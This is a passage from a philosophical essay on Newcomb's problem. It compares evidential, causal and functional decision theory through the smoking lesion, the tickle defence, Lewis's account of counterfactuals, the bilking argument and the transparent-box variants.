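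Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidential decision theorist sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor foresaw this, and the light could then be on only if the box holds the cheque. If she takes it for free, the light would be on whenever the box holds the cheque and half the time when it holds the bill, so the cheque has a probability of 2/3. She does the same sums if the light is off:

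Light on, pay: $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000

Light on, take for free: 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667

Light off, pay: 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667

Light off, take for free: −$4,000

She pays whatever the light shows. But the coin gave everyone an even chance of the cheque, so people who always pay lose an average of $2,000. She knows this in advance, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains an average of $1,000. Wells shows that the advice is the same with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

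An evidential decision theorist could object that she would do just as well as the causal decision theorist if she could bind herself beforehand to look and then not pay. Wells replies that the causal decision theorist can't bind herself either and still makes money. The evidential decision theorist can also defend each choice separately, since among people who see the light on, those who pay do average $333 more. But it's hard to see a theory as a good guide if someone who follows it will pay $2,000 to stop herself from following it later. Causal decision theory has a similar problem, since a buyer who follows it keeps paying $1 for boxes worth $0.75, so winnings in unusual games don't clearly favour either theory.

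### The smoking lesion

A more familiar objection to EDT is that it tells people to avoid bad news even when the avoidance does them no good. Philosophers usually illustrate this with the case of the smoking gene, often known as the smoking lesion. The frequencies below are invented, and describe 1,000 people:

| Invented figures | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
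|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 160 | 80 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Without the gene | 40 | 4 (10%) | 760 | 76 (10%) |
| Everyone | 200 | 84 (42%) | 800 | 96 (12%) |

With Cavalcanti's values of 1 for the pleasure of smoking and −100 for cancer, the rates in the bottom row give smoking an expected value of 1 − 42 = −41 and not smoking an expected value of −12. So, according to EDT, it seems you should not smoke. But in each of the other rows, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, so you would be better off by 1 if you smoked, whether or not you have the gene.

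Some people would accept the advice not to smoke, but most evidential decision theorists agree that you should smoke. They rely on the tickle defence to deny that their theory implies otherwise.

### The tickle defence

The most natural way for the gene to make people smoke is by making them want to. Suppose everyone with the gene feels a particular craving and nobody else does. If you notice this craving, you know you belong in the top row. That is bad news, but you have it before you decide. In the top row, 50% of both smokers and non-smokers get cancer, so smoking is worth 1 − 50 = −49 and not smoking is worth −50. Under EDT, you should now smoke.

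The craving only has to be the sole route by which the gene affects your choice, even if it is an imperfect sign of the gene. Once you know whether you have the craving, it screens off the gene from your choice. Your choice then gives you no further evidence about the gene, just as a barometer reading gives you no further evidence about a storm once you know the air pressure.

Ellery Eells generalised this defence in the early 1980s to people who feel no particular craving. He thought a common cause could make a rational person act only by giving her certain beliefs and desires (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). So if she knows what she believes and wants, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause. Eells called this self-knowledge a "metatickle".

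Lewis replied that the defence works for fully rational people who know their own minds, but that a decision theory should also guide everyone else. Someone may misjudge how much she wants a cigarette, or smoke partly out of habit. Her smoking could still be evidence that she has the gene, and EDT might wrongly recommend that she abstain. Huttegger answers that we should compare the two theories at their best, since real people may also fail to do what CDT requires, such as weighing every relevant causal hypothesis. That is reasonable if we want to know which theory is correct, but it doesn't help a smoker who is unsure of her own motives.

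*Metatickles and Ratificationism* adds that even if the act stopped being evidence by the end of deliberation, Eells's method would not always lead to the right act. The defence works most clearly when one option is better in every column, as smoking is here.

### Whether the defence leads to two-boxing

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is also better whatever was predicted, and Eells thought his defence applied there too. If your beliefs and desires led to both your choice and the prediction, then once you know them, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the closed box. The million is then equally probable whichever option you take, so EDT recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. On this view, the two theories agree about Newcomb's problem for anyone who knows her own beliefs and desires well enough.

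She would need to know herself extremely well. Taking both boxes becomes better news only when the probability of the million is less than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If R is 0.9, the difference starts at 0.8, so her self-knowledge has to remove nearly all of it.

Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get her that far. Suppose she starts undecided. One-boxing is better news, so she becomes more confident that she will take one box. As she does, she learns about her own leanings, so the act itself carries less news. Eventually the difference falls to 0.001, and the two options are equally good. In Skyrms's model she stops there, nearly sure that she will take one box but, as he put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

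Huttegger thinks she has no reason to stop at a tie. Her act still gives her some evidence about the box, so she has more to learn about herself. If she goes on thinking, the difference shrinks further, two-boxing becomes slightly better, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. He proves this only for people whose deliberation eventually uncovers everything they could learn from their acts. The result can fail for someone who believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does.

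Many evidential decision theorists think that in Newcomb's problem, your choice is normally still evidence about the prediction after you have noticed your own desires and beliefs, so they answer that EDT takes one box. Everyone at the boxes wants money and knows the rules, so noticing these things about yourself doesn't tell you whether the predictor expected you to one-box. One-boxers and two-boxers differ in where their reasoning leads, and they find this out by finishing it. A comment on *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* contrasts giving up smoking with making a choice that a copy of you also faces. If you give up smoking only to avoid cancer, your reason for doing so means that giving up is no longer good news about your risk of cancer. But your copy shares whatever reason you have for a choice, so your choice remains good evidence of what the copy does.

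Whether you should take one box or both under EDT depends on how the predictor works. If she detected a leaning that you can notice in yourself before you choose, your choice gives you little further evidence about her prediction, and you should take both boxes. If she followed your reasoning to its conclusion, your choice still gives you evidence, and you should take one. Ahmed can therefore consistently smoke in the smoking lesion problem and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

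### Why the mechanism still matters

To an evidential decision theorist, how the prediction was made matters only if it affects the probabilities. Suppose the prediction is still secret and, given everything you know about yourself, you think the speaker is 90% likely to be right whichever option you choose. On this view, you should take one box, and you don't need to know whether the speaker used a brain scan, a simulation or long acquaintance with you. In MacAskill's series of cases, the person who fills the box gradually understands less of what they are doing, but the advice does not suddenly change as long as the probabilities stay the same.

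But learning how the predictions are made can change the probabilities. Suppose you learn that the speaker, like MacAskill's predictor of the Scots and the English, bases predictions only on nationality. You already know your nationality, so your choice gives you no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. The speaker's track record hasn't changed, but it no longer gives the probability that the speaker is right about you if you choose differently from most of your compatriots.

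## Whether "the speaker would have said otherwise" shows a causal link

The counterfactual argument moves from "had I chosen otherwise, the speaker would have said otherwise" to "my choice causes what the speaker said". We often find causes this way. If the window would not have broken without the stone, we conclude that the stone broke it. David Lewis defined causation in terms of such conditionals, yet he defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Whether he could consistently hold both views depends on when a sentence with "would" is true.

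### The standard reading

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, uses the example of his own typing. If he were typing different words, tomorrow would be different because those words would be on the page. But it is hard to say anything clearly true about how yesterday would have been different. In ordinary cases, later events depend counterfactually on earlier ones and not the other way round.

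Some conversations seem to be exceptions. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. If he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack, who is usually generous, would help him. Lewis thinks this second argument can persuade us, but not for long. When we then ask whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask, we again assume that the quarrel happened and that asking would be useless.

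Lewis concludes that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how we read them. He calls the non-backtracking reading standard. On that reading, Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks despite the quarrel. We often mark a switch to backtracking by saying "would have to have been" instead of "would have been".

On Lewis's definition, one event causes another if a chain of counterfactual dependences links them, with every conditional in the chain given the standard reading. So your choice caused the speaker's words only if they depend on it on that reading.

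### Which world is closest

Lewis's general rule uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. When A is possible, "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. We can't get definite answers from the rule until we know what counts as similar.

Kit Fine objected that the obvious way of judging similarity gives the wrong results. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and the signal fails is far more like ours than a world that has been through a nuclear war. In reply, Lewis assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic and that the button works, and compares four worlds in which Nixon presses it:

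- The past is exactly the same until just before he presses it. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, contrary to our laws, and war follows.
- Nothing violates our laws. Because they are deterministic, the whole past must then be different.
- A few extra neurons fire, and a second small violation stops the signal. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and he remembers pressing it.
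- A few extra neurons fire, and then a vast number of further violations stop the signal and remove every trace of what he did.

We think there would have been a war, so the first world should count as the closest. To get this result, Lewis ranks four considerations. The most important is to avoid large, widespread violations of law. The second is to maximize the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly. The third is to avoid small violations, and the fourth, approximate similarity, counts for little or nothing.

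We can apply this ranking to the two boxes. Suppose you took only the closed box, as the predictor foresaw, and we want to know what would have happened if you had taken both. The main candidates are:

- **Late change.** Everything is the same until just before you choose, including the prediction. A small violation in your brain then makes you take both boxes, and you leave with $1,001,000.
- **Early change.** A small violation before the prediction turns you into someone who will take both boxes. The predictor notices, and you leave with $1,000.
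- **No violation.** The past is different all the way back, the predictor foresees that you will take both boxes, and you again leave with $1,000.

The world with the late change is the closest. It needs no larger violation than the early change, and its facts match the actual ones exactly for longer. It is also closer than the last world, which avoids the violation, because Lewis ranks an exact match of the past above avoiding a small violation. So step (1) is false on the standard reading. The predictor's excellent record makes no difference, because a wrong prediction does not break a law of nature.

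Lewis does allow the last moments before an event to differ. For example, a match lying a foot from the matchbox could not have been struck at noon unless it had started moving slightly earlier. But he expects that the change could happen in many ways, so there is usually no definite answer to how the immediate past would have been different. The exception therefore doesn't show that a speaker who finished talking a fraction of a second before you chose would have said something else, since a few neurons firing in your head would not require different words from the speaker. A prediction written down yesterday was made far too early for the exception to apply.

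Lewis chose not to make the past fixed by definition because he wanted to leave room for time travel and precognition (direct knowledge of the future). If the speaker had precognition, step (1) might be true even on the standard reading. But we would first need evidence that the speaker had it, and the conditional alone does not provide that.

### The dilemma for the counterfactual argument

Step (1) would support the claim that the choice causes the prediction only on the standard reading, where it is false for an ordinary predictor. It is true of a reliable predictor on the backtracking reading, but then it doesn't support the causal claim. On that reading, if Jim had asked for help today, there would have to have been no quarrel yesterday, but his request would only be a sign that there had been no quarrel, not the cause of its absence.

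The argument seems convincing because the same words can be read both ways. We accept step (1) while thinking about how skilled the speaker is, so we give it the backtracking reading. We then draw the conclusion we would normally draw from a standard counterfactual. To avoid this mistake, a defender of step (3) has to show that the standard reading is true or define causation differently, as Huw Price does.

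One could also reject Lewis's account of the standard reading. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga uses processes that normally run in only one direction, such as milk mixing into coffee, to argue that Lewis's ranking fails to keep the past independent of the present in many ordinary cases. If he is right, Lewis has not explained why we hold the past fixed. But this is a poor reason to think that yesterday's quarrel depends on what Jim does today, and it is more plausible that we need a better explanation.

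### When counterfactuals and causes come apart

Gibbard and Harper built their 1978 version of causal decision theory on Stalnaker's conditionals. They define the expected value of an act A as:

U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, S would obtain) × D(S)

S is a possible outcome and D(S) is how desirable it is. Gibbard and Harper also define a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold under one act exactly when it would hold under the other. They think the contents of the closed box meet this condition, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

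In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst (2013) works through their reasoning by assigning desirabilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101 to the four payoffs, which range from $0 to $1,001,000. If the contents of the boxes are independent of the choice, two-boxing scores higher, as in the usual causal calculation.

But Dorst thinks this formula really recommends one-boxing. He asks why you should be so confident that the predictor is right about you. The natural explanation, he thinks, is that she is right in nearly all the nearby worlds where you face this choice. For simplicity, suppose she is right in all of them. Then:

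- In the closest world where you take one box, she foresaw it and the million is there.
- In the closest world where you take both, she foresaw that, and the closed box is empty.
- So the million would be there if you took one box and would not be there if you took both.
- One-boxing is therefore worth 100 and two-boxing is worth 10.

Dorst thinks it obvious that the contents are in some sense causally independent of the choice. He therefore infers that Gibbard and Harper have defined causal independence wrongly, not that the choice causes the prediction. Causal decision theorists must then either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory or stop using counterfactuals to state their own.

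This argument relies on a sense of "nearby" worlds that Lewis would reject. Dorst's example of a suitable predictor lives in a deterministic world, knows all the relevant facts and laws, and calculates what you will do. On Lewis's ranking, the closest world where you choose otherwise is one where a small violation of the laws occurs after she finishes calculating, so her prediction is wrong there.

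Dorst asks how you could be confident in the predictor if you thought she was wrong in many nearby worlds, since for all you know you are in one of them. He assumes that the worlds relevant to the counterfactual largely overlap with the worlds you might be in. On Lewis's account they need not, because you can be certain that nothing ever violates the laws of nature and still accept that the closest world in which you choose differently contains a violation. So you can expect the predictor to be right and still think she would have been wrong if you had chosen otherwise.

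Dorst's second example doesn't involve a predictor. Suppose today is your only chance ever to visit the zoo. If you went, it would have been true a year ago that you were one year away from going to the zoo, and if you stayed at home, it would have been false. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, a fact about last year therefore depends causally on what you do today, and Dorst rightly finds this unacceptable.

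Lewis had already set aside cases like Dorst's zoo example. His claim that the past does not depend on the present covers only conditionals in which each half is entirely about its own time, and "you were a year away from visiting the zoo" is partly about what you do now. Gallow similarly points out that if you had not played cards, you would not have played poker, but playing cards did not cause you to play poker, because the two are not separate events. Dorst's example does show that we can't infer causation from a true counterfactual without checking that the events are separate. But the speaker's words are a separate event from your choice, so whatever connects them must differ from the link in the zoo example.

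### Gallow's alternative to small miracles

Many people find it hard to accept that if you had chosen differently, something would have violated the laws of nature. The philosopher Cian Dorr avoids this by saying that the past would have been slightly different, back to the beginning of the universe. That is also hard to accept if we want to hold fixed everything your choice does not influence.

Gallow shows that either view leads causal decision theorists into trouble. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them, and you have to take one of these bets:

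| | Nothing violates the laws | Something violates the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take A. But suppose choosing differently would have involved a violation. If you are going to take A and win $10, you must think B would have paid $11. If you are going to take B and win $1, you must think A would have paid nothing. Either way B looks better, so causal decision theory recommends it. A bet on the initial state of the universe causes the same problem for people who think the past would have been different if they had chosen differently.

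Gallow proposes to evaluate these conditionals with a causal model made of equations like Sjölander's. To find out what would have happened had a variable been different, we intervene on it and recalculate only what it influences. Suppose you took one box, the predictor foresaw it, and you have $1,000,000. If we change the choice to both boxes, the prediction stays the same because the choice does not influence it, and you would have $1,001,000. This calculation does not require us to decide whether a law was violated or the universe began differently. Gallow likewise holds the laws and the initial state fixed in the bets on them, so causal decision theory recommends the sensible bet in both cases.

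In a deterministic world, the same initial state and the same laws lead to the same choice. So Gallow has to explain how he can accept all of these:

- If you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws.
- If you had chosen differently, the initial state would have been the same.
- If you had chosen differently, something would have been different.

Together they lead to a contradiction if we may combine the things that would have been true on one supposition and draw conclusions from them. Gallow rejects this rule. He requires every combination of values in a causal model to be possible. The laws and the initial state leave only one possible choice, so no such model can include all three.

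As a result, his theory doesn't settle whether either the laws or the initial state would have been different. Gallow accepts this, and he is unsure what you should do if a bet depends on both at once. He compares this to a coin you could have tossed but didn't. Nothing you could have done would definitely have made it land heads or definitely have made it land tails, but tossing it would have made it land one way or the other. Similarly, perhaps you cannot control the laws or the initial state individually, but it is unclear whether you control the combination. This gap in the theory doesn't affect the question about the speaker.

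Gallow's account also makes the counterfactual argument circular. He says we must know how a choice fits into the world's causal structure before we can evaluate a causal counterfactual about it. Step (1) is true if the choice influences the speaker's words and false if it doesn't, so we must already know that the influence exists before we can use step (1) as evidence for it.

### Acting on the backtracking reading

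One-boxers can accept all of this and still think that they should act on the backtracking reading. They would then give up step (3) and go directly from the first two steps to the advice in step (4). Horgan (1981) defends this view in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*. He agrees with Lewis that counterfactuals are vague, but thinks that Newcomb's problem is one of the special contexts that call for backtracking.

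Suppose you are completely certain that the predictor is right. If she is right, it follows logically that the million is there if you take one box and not there if you take both. To imagine leaving with $1,001,000, you have to imagine that she is wrong, which you are certain will not happen. Horgan thinks that this logical dependence matters more than the lack of causal dependence. It comes only from the assumption that the prediction is correct, whereas in functional decision theory the dependence exists because the prediction and the choice are results of the same computation.

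A two-boxer will object that we could get a logical connection by holding almost anything fixed. If we hold fixed that the million is in the box, it follows that you get $1,001,000 by taking both. So Horgan needs a reason to hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the box's contents vary.

According to the blogger thiagovscoelho's *Against Newcomb* (2025), Horgan later gave such a reason in terms of "act-independent knowledge", meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on evidence about which act you will perform. In Newcomb's problem, you know from the predictor's record that the prediction will almost certainly match your choice, even if you have no idea what you will choose. You don't have this kind of knowledge about whether the million is there. Horgan thinks you may therefore ignore the outcomes in which the prediction fails.

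thiagovscoelho objects that no such knowledge is possible, because to know that two things match, you must either know both of them or know how they are connected. If you know how they are connected and can still deliberate freely, he thinks you can no longer be sure of the match. This seems too strict. A teacher who has seen two pupils hand in identical homework every week for a year can be confident that this week's answers match before reading either set, and without knowing which pupil copies the other. The teacher does have to assume that this week is like the others, and you have to make a similar assumption about the predictor.

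Horgan's reasoning also seems to apply to the smoking gene, which is a more serious problem for him. If almost everyone who smokes has the gene and almost nobody else does, you could know, without any evidence about whether you will smoke, that your choice will almost certainly match your genes. By Horgan's standard, you could then ignore the possibility of smoking without the gene, and you should give up smoking. Most one-boxers do not want to accept that conclusion.

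Horgan also compares two arguments about what is in your power, again for a perfect predictor:

- For one-boxing: you lack the power to make the prediction false, but you can take one box or both. So you have the power to get $1,000,000 or $1,000, and lack the power to get $1,001,000 or nothing. You should take one box.
- For two-boxing: if the million is there, you have the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it is not, you have the power to get $1,000 or nothing. In either case, taking both boxes gets you the better of the two results.

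These arguments differ only in what they treat as a limit on your power. The limit is the match between prediction and choice in the argument for one-boxing, and what the box already contains in the argument for two-boxing. Horgan eventually decided that he could not show two-boxing to be irrational. He called Newcomb's problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between two principles that both belong to rationality.

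### Whether a two-boxer can state her aim

In *Two-boxing is irrational*, the philosopher Harold Noonan doubts that ordinary English rules out backtracking in the way Gibbard and Harper need. Someone known to insist on eight hours' sleep can truthfully say, "If I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten." Likewise, a person who has not yet decided how many boxes to take seems entitled to say, "If I were to take one box, I would get a million." Gibbard and Harper must call this statement false if she goes on to take both.

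Gibbard and Harper can stipulate what their conditionals mean, so Noonan does not rest his case on this point. He asks what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. She isn't trying to get a million, because she expects the closed box to be empty. Nor can she justify her choice by saying that she wants more than nothing, since all her evidence is that she would get more than nothing by taking one box. Her only aim seems to be getting more than she *would* get if she took one box.

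Noonan thinks an aim stated with "would" can justify an act only if it leads to a plain aim, one that can be stated without "would". Suppose a businesswoman wants to do better than her rival would have done in her place, and she believes he would have made $1 million. This gives her the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which is a reason to turn down an easy deal worth $900,000. But if she can make either $2 million or $3 million, the aim of beating her rival gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. Noonan argues that the two-boxer has no plain aim that favours taking both boxes, so two-boxing is irrational.

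A two-boxer could answer that she simply aims to leave with the $1,000 in the open box. Noonan would presumably reply that she wants this money only as part of her total, which will almost certainly be higher if she takes one box. She could also reject his principle. People choosing between options usually want to know which one would leave them better off, which means comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Lewis had already accepted in 1981 that two-boxers rely on counterfactuals, while one-boxers rely on plain conditionals such as "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire". Noonan needs an independent reason to think that relying on counterfactuals makes two-boxers irrational, and the example of the businesswoman doesn't clearly provide one.

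### Dependence as an assumption about the game

Some game theorists think that one-boxers and two-boxers start from different assumptions. *Contingent free choice* (Fourny 2019) uses Lewis's framework of closest worlds but leaves open how to order them. Under what Fourny calls independent free choice, the past would have been the same whatever you chose, which leads to two-boxing. Under contingent free choice, you could still have acted differently, but the prediction would then have been different too, because the predictor is right in every world we consider. This leads to one-boxing.

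Fourny stresses that nothing travels into the past on either assumption. He compares a choice and its prediction to two entangled particles, whose measurements along the same axis agree even though neither result has to cause the other. He argues that if one measurement had given the opposite result, the other would have too.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies this idea to games in which players take turns. In one game, Peter moves first and can refuse to deal with Mary, in which case both get 0. If he cooperates, Mary can either cooperate, so that each gets 1, or cheat, so that she gets 2 and Peter gets −1. In standard game theory, Mary would cheat if she had the chance, so Peter refuses and they both get 0. But suppose Mary believes that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and refused. She then compares 1 for cooperating with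 0 for cheating, so she cooperates and they both get 1.

This explains how people who reason like one-boxers can keep promises that standard game theorists would expect them to break. But when Mary moves, she knows that Peter has already cooperated, so a two-boxer would tell her to take the 2. To answer, Mary has to insist that Peter would not have cooperated if she were going to cheat, which is step (1) on the backtracking reading.

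Fourny and colleagues consider both ways of reasoning rational. This is plausible if we can choose our assumptions when we set up a game. For an actual speaker, though, we want to know which assumption is correct, and their framework gives us no way to find out. They also say that for random variables, counterfactual dependence means statistical dependence, which holds equally in both directions. In that sense, a falling barometer needle and a storm also depend on each other, and one-boxing needs no more support than evidential decision theorists already give it. Fourny's later paper distinguishes counterfactuals from correlations, but he then has to explain what, beyond the correlation, makes the counterfactual true.

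### Whether two-boxers can accept step (1)

John Martin Fischer, a philosopher of free will, thinks that two-boxers need not reject backtracking, even when they decide what to do. He argues that they can accept that the predictor would have foreseen a different choice and still rely on the dominance argument. Carlson, in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (1998), finds this argument ingenious but unsuccessful. Fischer replied in *Newcomb's Problem* (2001).

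Carlson's side of this dispute is attractive. As the example of the moviegoer and her windshield showed, the dominance argument works only if the same column of the payoff table would have applied whichever option the chooser took. Someone who accepts step (1) seems to deny that. If you took both boxes and found the closed one empty, she has to agree that you would have found the million if you had taken only the closed one.

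A two-boxer could try to separate what would have been true from what you can bring about. Perhaps you would have found the million if you had taken one box, but only because you would have been a different kind of person from the start, and by the time you face the boxes you can no longer become that person. She can then accept step (1) as a remark about what a different choice would have indicated, much as we accept that Jim would have asked for help only if there had been no quarrel. But she still uses the standard reading to decide what to do. If a one-boxer persuaded her that the backtracking conditional gives the real value of each option, she would lose her dominance argument.

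### What people's judgements can show

Lewis's claims about the two readings are partly about how people talk, so evidence about ordinary speakers could count against him. If most people backtracked in everyday conversation without prompting, he would be wrong to call the other reading standard. But the inference to causation would be no better. People who backtrack would be saying something true when they said that the speaker would have said otherwise, yet the prediction and the choice could still be two effects of a common cause.

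Evidence about what people do is even harder to interpret. Arif Ahmed has suggested that people vote in large elections partly because they treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote. According to thiagovscoelho, Ahmed cites students who were asked about a Canadian referendum in 1992. Those who planned to vote Yes expected a larger Yes share than those who planned to vote No. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez replies that the students may instead have planned to vote Yes because they expected Yes to win and wanted to be on the winning side.

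Even if Ahmed is right about the students, their behaviour would not settle whether they were reasoning well. They might vote because voting would be a good sign, as an evidential decision theorist would, or because they mistakenly believe that their vote influences other people's. Someone who saw only that they voted could not tell which explanation was right, and neither would show that a vote causes anyone else to vote the same way.

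## What changes when the prediction is heard before the choice

In the opening case, the speaker tells you "You will take only the closed box" before you choose, so the words can influence your choice in the ordinary forward direction. You might take one box because the speaker sounded sure, or take both to prove the speaker wrong. So even on the standard reading of "would", it may be true that you would have chosen differently if you had heard something else.

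Hearing a prediction can affect your choice, but it doesn't follow that if you had chosen differently, you would have heard something else. Suppose you go to the door because the doorbell rang. If you had stayed in your chair, the bell would still have rung. When people hear a prediction before choosing, it may match their choice only because they did what the speaker said they would do. A secret prediction can't influence people this way, so if secret predictions closely match choices, the match needs some other explanation.

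### Four kinds of hearer

A *policy* is a rule that says what to do for each thing one might hear or see. If the speaker can say only "one box" or "both boxes", a hearer can have one of four policies:

| Policy | On hearing "one box" | On hearing "both boxes" | Announcements that can be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one | Takes one | "One box" |
| Always two-box | Takes both | Takes both | "Both boxes" |
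| Do as predicted | Takes one | Takes both | Either |
| Do the opposite | Takes both | Takes one | Neither |

The speaker has to know something about people who always make the same choice to predict them reliably. With people who do as predicted, the speaker will be right whichever choice they announce. The speaker can't announce a correct prediction to someone who does the opposite, however much they know about that person. They could still secretly write down a correct prediction, for example by saying "one box" aloud and writing "both boxes".

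This makes a record of heard predictions harder to interpret. Suppose 200 people each hear a prediction: 140 do whatever is predicted, 30 always take one box and 30 always take both. The speaker knows nothing about any of them and tosses a coin to decide what to say. On average, the speaker is right about all 140 who do as predicted and half of the other 60. That includes 85 of the 100 people who take one box and 85 of the 100 who take both. So R is 0.85 for either choice, as Neal's definition requires, although the speaker cannot predict anyone's choice.

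A truthful speaker who recognises people who do the opposite of what they hear predicted will also say nothing to them. The speaker's record then looks better because it leaves those people out.

### Public forecasts and fixed points

Social scientists face the same difficulty when they publish forecasts. In 1954, Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish an accurate election forecast if some voters will react by switching to the predicted winner or the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked a similar question about price forecasts that year. All three concluded that an accurate public forecast is possible under fairly general conditions. The forecaster has to find a forecast that will be correct after people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*, because the reaction to it produces the same value.

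For example, suppose the speaker announces a probability, p, that you will take one box. You dislike being predictable, so you become less likely to take one box as p rises. Your probability of one-boxing is:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If the speaker announces 0.9, you take one box with a probability of only 0.36. If the speaker learns this and announces 0.36 instead, the probability rises to 0.684. The forecast is accurate only if p equals f(p):

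p = 0.9 − 0.6p

1.6p = 0.9

p = 0.5625

If the reaction f(p) is continuous, meaning that it never jumps as the forecast p changes, at least one forecast is accurate. On a graph, the curve f(p) is on or above the line where the reaction equals the forecast at p = 0, because no probability is less than 0, and on or below that line at p = 1, because no probability is more than 1. An unbroken curve therefore has to meet the line somewhere.

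A hearer can make every forecast inaccurate by switching abruptly between choices. Suppose the speaker announces the probability that you will one-box, and you take both boxes if it is above 0.5 and one box otherwise. Your probability of one-boxing is then always 0 or 1 and never matches the forecast. If your probability of one-boxing is instead always whatever the speaker announces, every forecast is accurate, but the influence runs only from the speaker to your choice.

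To find the fixed point, the speaker must know how you would react, which may be difficult. The result also concerns accurate probabilities, and a forecaster can give an accurate probability without knowing what you will do. In the example, announcing "one box" without a probability amounts to p = 1, and you would then take one box only 30% of the time. If the speaker announced "both boxes", you would take both only 10% of the time. So a speaker who makes announcements like these and is almost always right can't have been talking mainly to people who react this way.

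### The bilking argument

The possibility of defying a prediction is also the basis of a well-known argument against backward causation, which Antony Flew and Max Black developed in the 1950s. Philosophers call it the bilking argument, from an old word for cheating. Suppose someone claims that a later event causes an earlier one. We could wait to see whether the earlier event happens and then act as follows:

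- If it has happened, we prevent its supposed cause.
- If it has not happened, we bring its supposed cause about.

If we can regularly prevent the later event after learning that the earlier one has happened, the two events are no longer correlated, and we have no reason to think that the later one causes the earlier one. If something keeps stopping us, the natural explanation is that the earlier event influences the later one.

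If you hear the prediction before you choose, you can easily test whether your choice affects it by trying to contradict it, such as by taking both boxes when the speaker says "one box". If you can do this whenever you like, the speaker's words don't causally depend on your choice. If you always end up taking one box despite planning to take both, it is more plausible that the words influenced your choice than that your choice influenced the words.

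Michael Dummett replied to the bilking argument with a story about a tribe whose young men go on a lion hunt to prove their bravery. They spend two days travelling, two hunting and two returning. Their chief dances for all six days, including the last two, when the hunt is already over, because he believes his dancing makes them brave. A critic tells him to find out first whether the men have been brave. If they have, he needn't dance, and if they haven't, dancing is useless.

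Dummett thought that this advice assumes too much. He argued that the chief can't consistently believe all of the following:

- His dancing tends to go with the men's earlier bravery.
- He is able to dance or not, as he chooses.
- He can find out whether the men were brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

But he could give up the last of these. Suppose that when he danced despite hearing that the men had been cowards, the report usually turned out to be false. He might then reasonably trust his dancing more than the reports.

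Dummett's reply suits a hidden prediction. While the box is closed, you don't know what the predictor foresaw, and your intention to take one box may be part of your best evidence about it. In Schmidt's story of the dwarfs, physics prevents the player from finding out in time. But if the speaker has just clearly said "one box" in front of you, you know what they said, regardless of what you intend to do. To use Dummett's reply, you would have to say that you might have misheard or that you are unable to take both boxes, and neither is easy to believe about an ordinary conversation.

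A speaker can make a prediction harder to defy by leaving out a detail the hearer needs. In the story about Damascus and Aleppo, Death tells the man that they will meet tomorrow but not where, so the man doesn't know which city to avoid.

### Transparent boxes

Knowing the prediction also changes what some decision theories recommend. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher described in 2006, both boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if she predicts that you will take that box alone *on seeing it full*. You see that it is full and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

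The condition about seeing the box full is necessary because, as Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out, someone might take both boxes on seeing the million and only one on seeing an empty box. With someone like that, the predictor couldn't follow the simpler rule of filling the box exactly when they end up taking only one.

Causal decision theorists take both boxes, as they do when the box is closed. Evidential decision theorists now take both too. When the box was closed, they took only one because doing so was good evidence that the million was there. Now they can see the million, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. The same applies in the opening case if you trust the speaker to have filled the box according to the prediction you heard.

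Functional decision theorists still take one box. They respond to what they see by asking what their decision procedure should output for that input, without holding the observation fixed when they compare the options. Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Let q be the probability that the chooser would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. The expected values are then:

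One box on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Both boxes on seeing the million: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

If q is 1, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. The $11,000 is low because the calculation gives a 99% weight to finding the box empty, even though the chooser can see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares justify this by saying that if her procedure led her to take both boxes, she would probably have seen an empty box instead.

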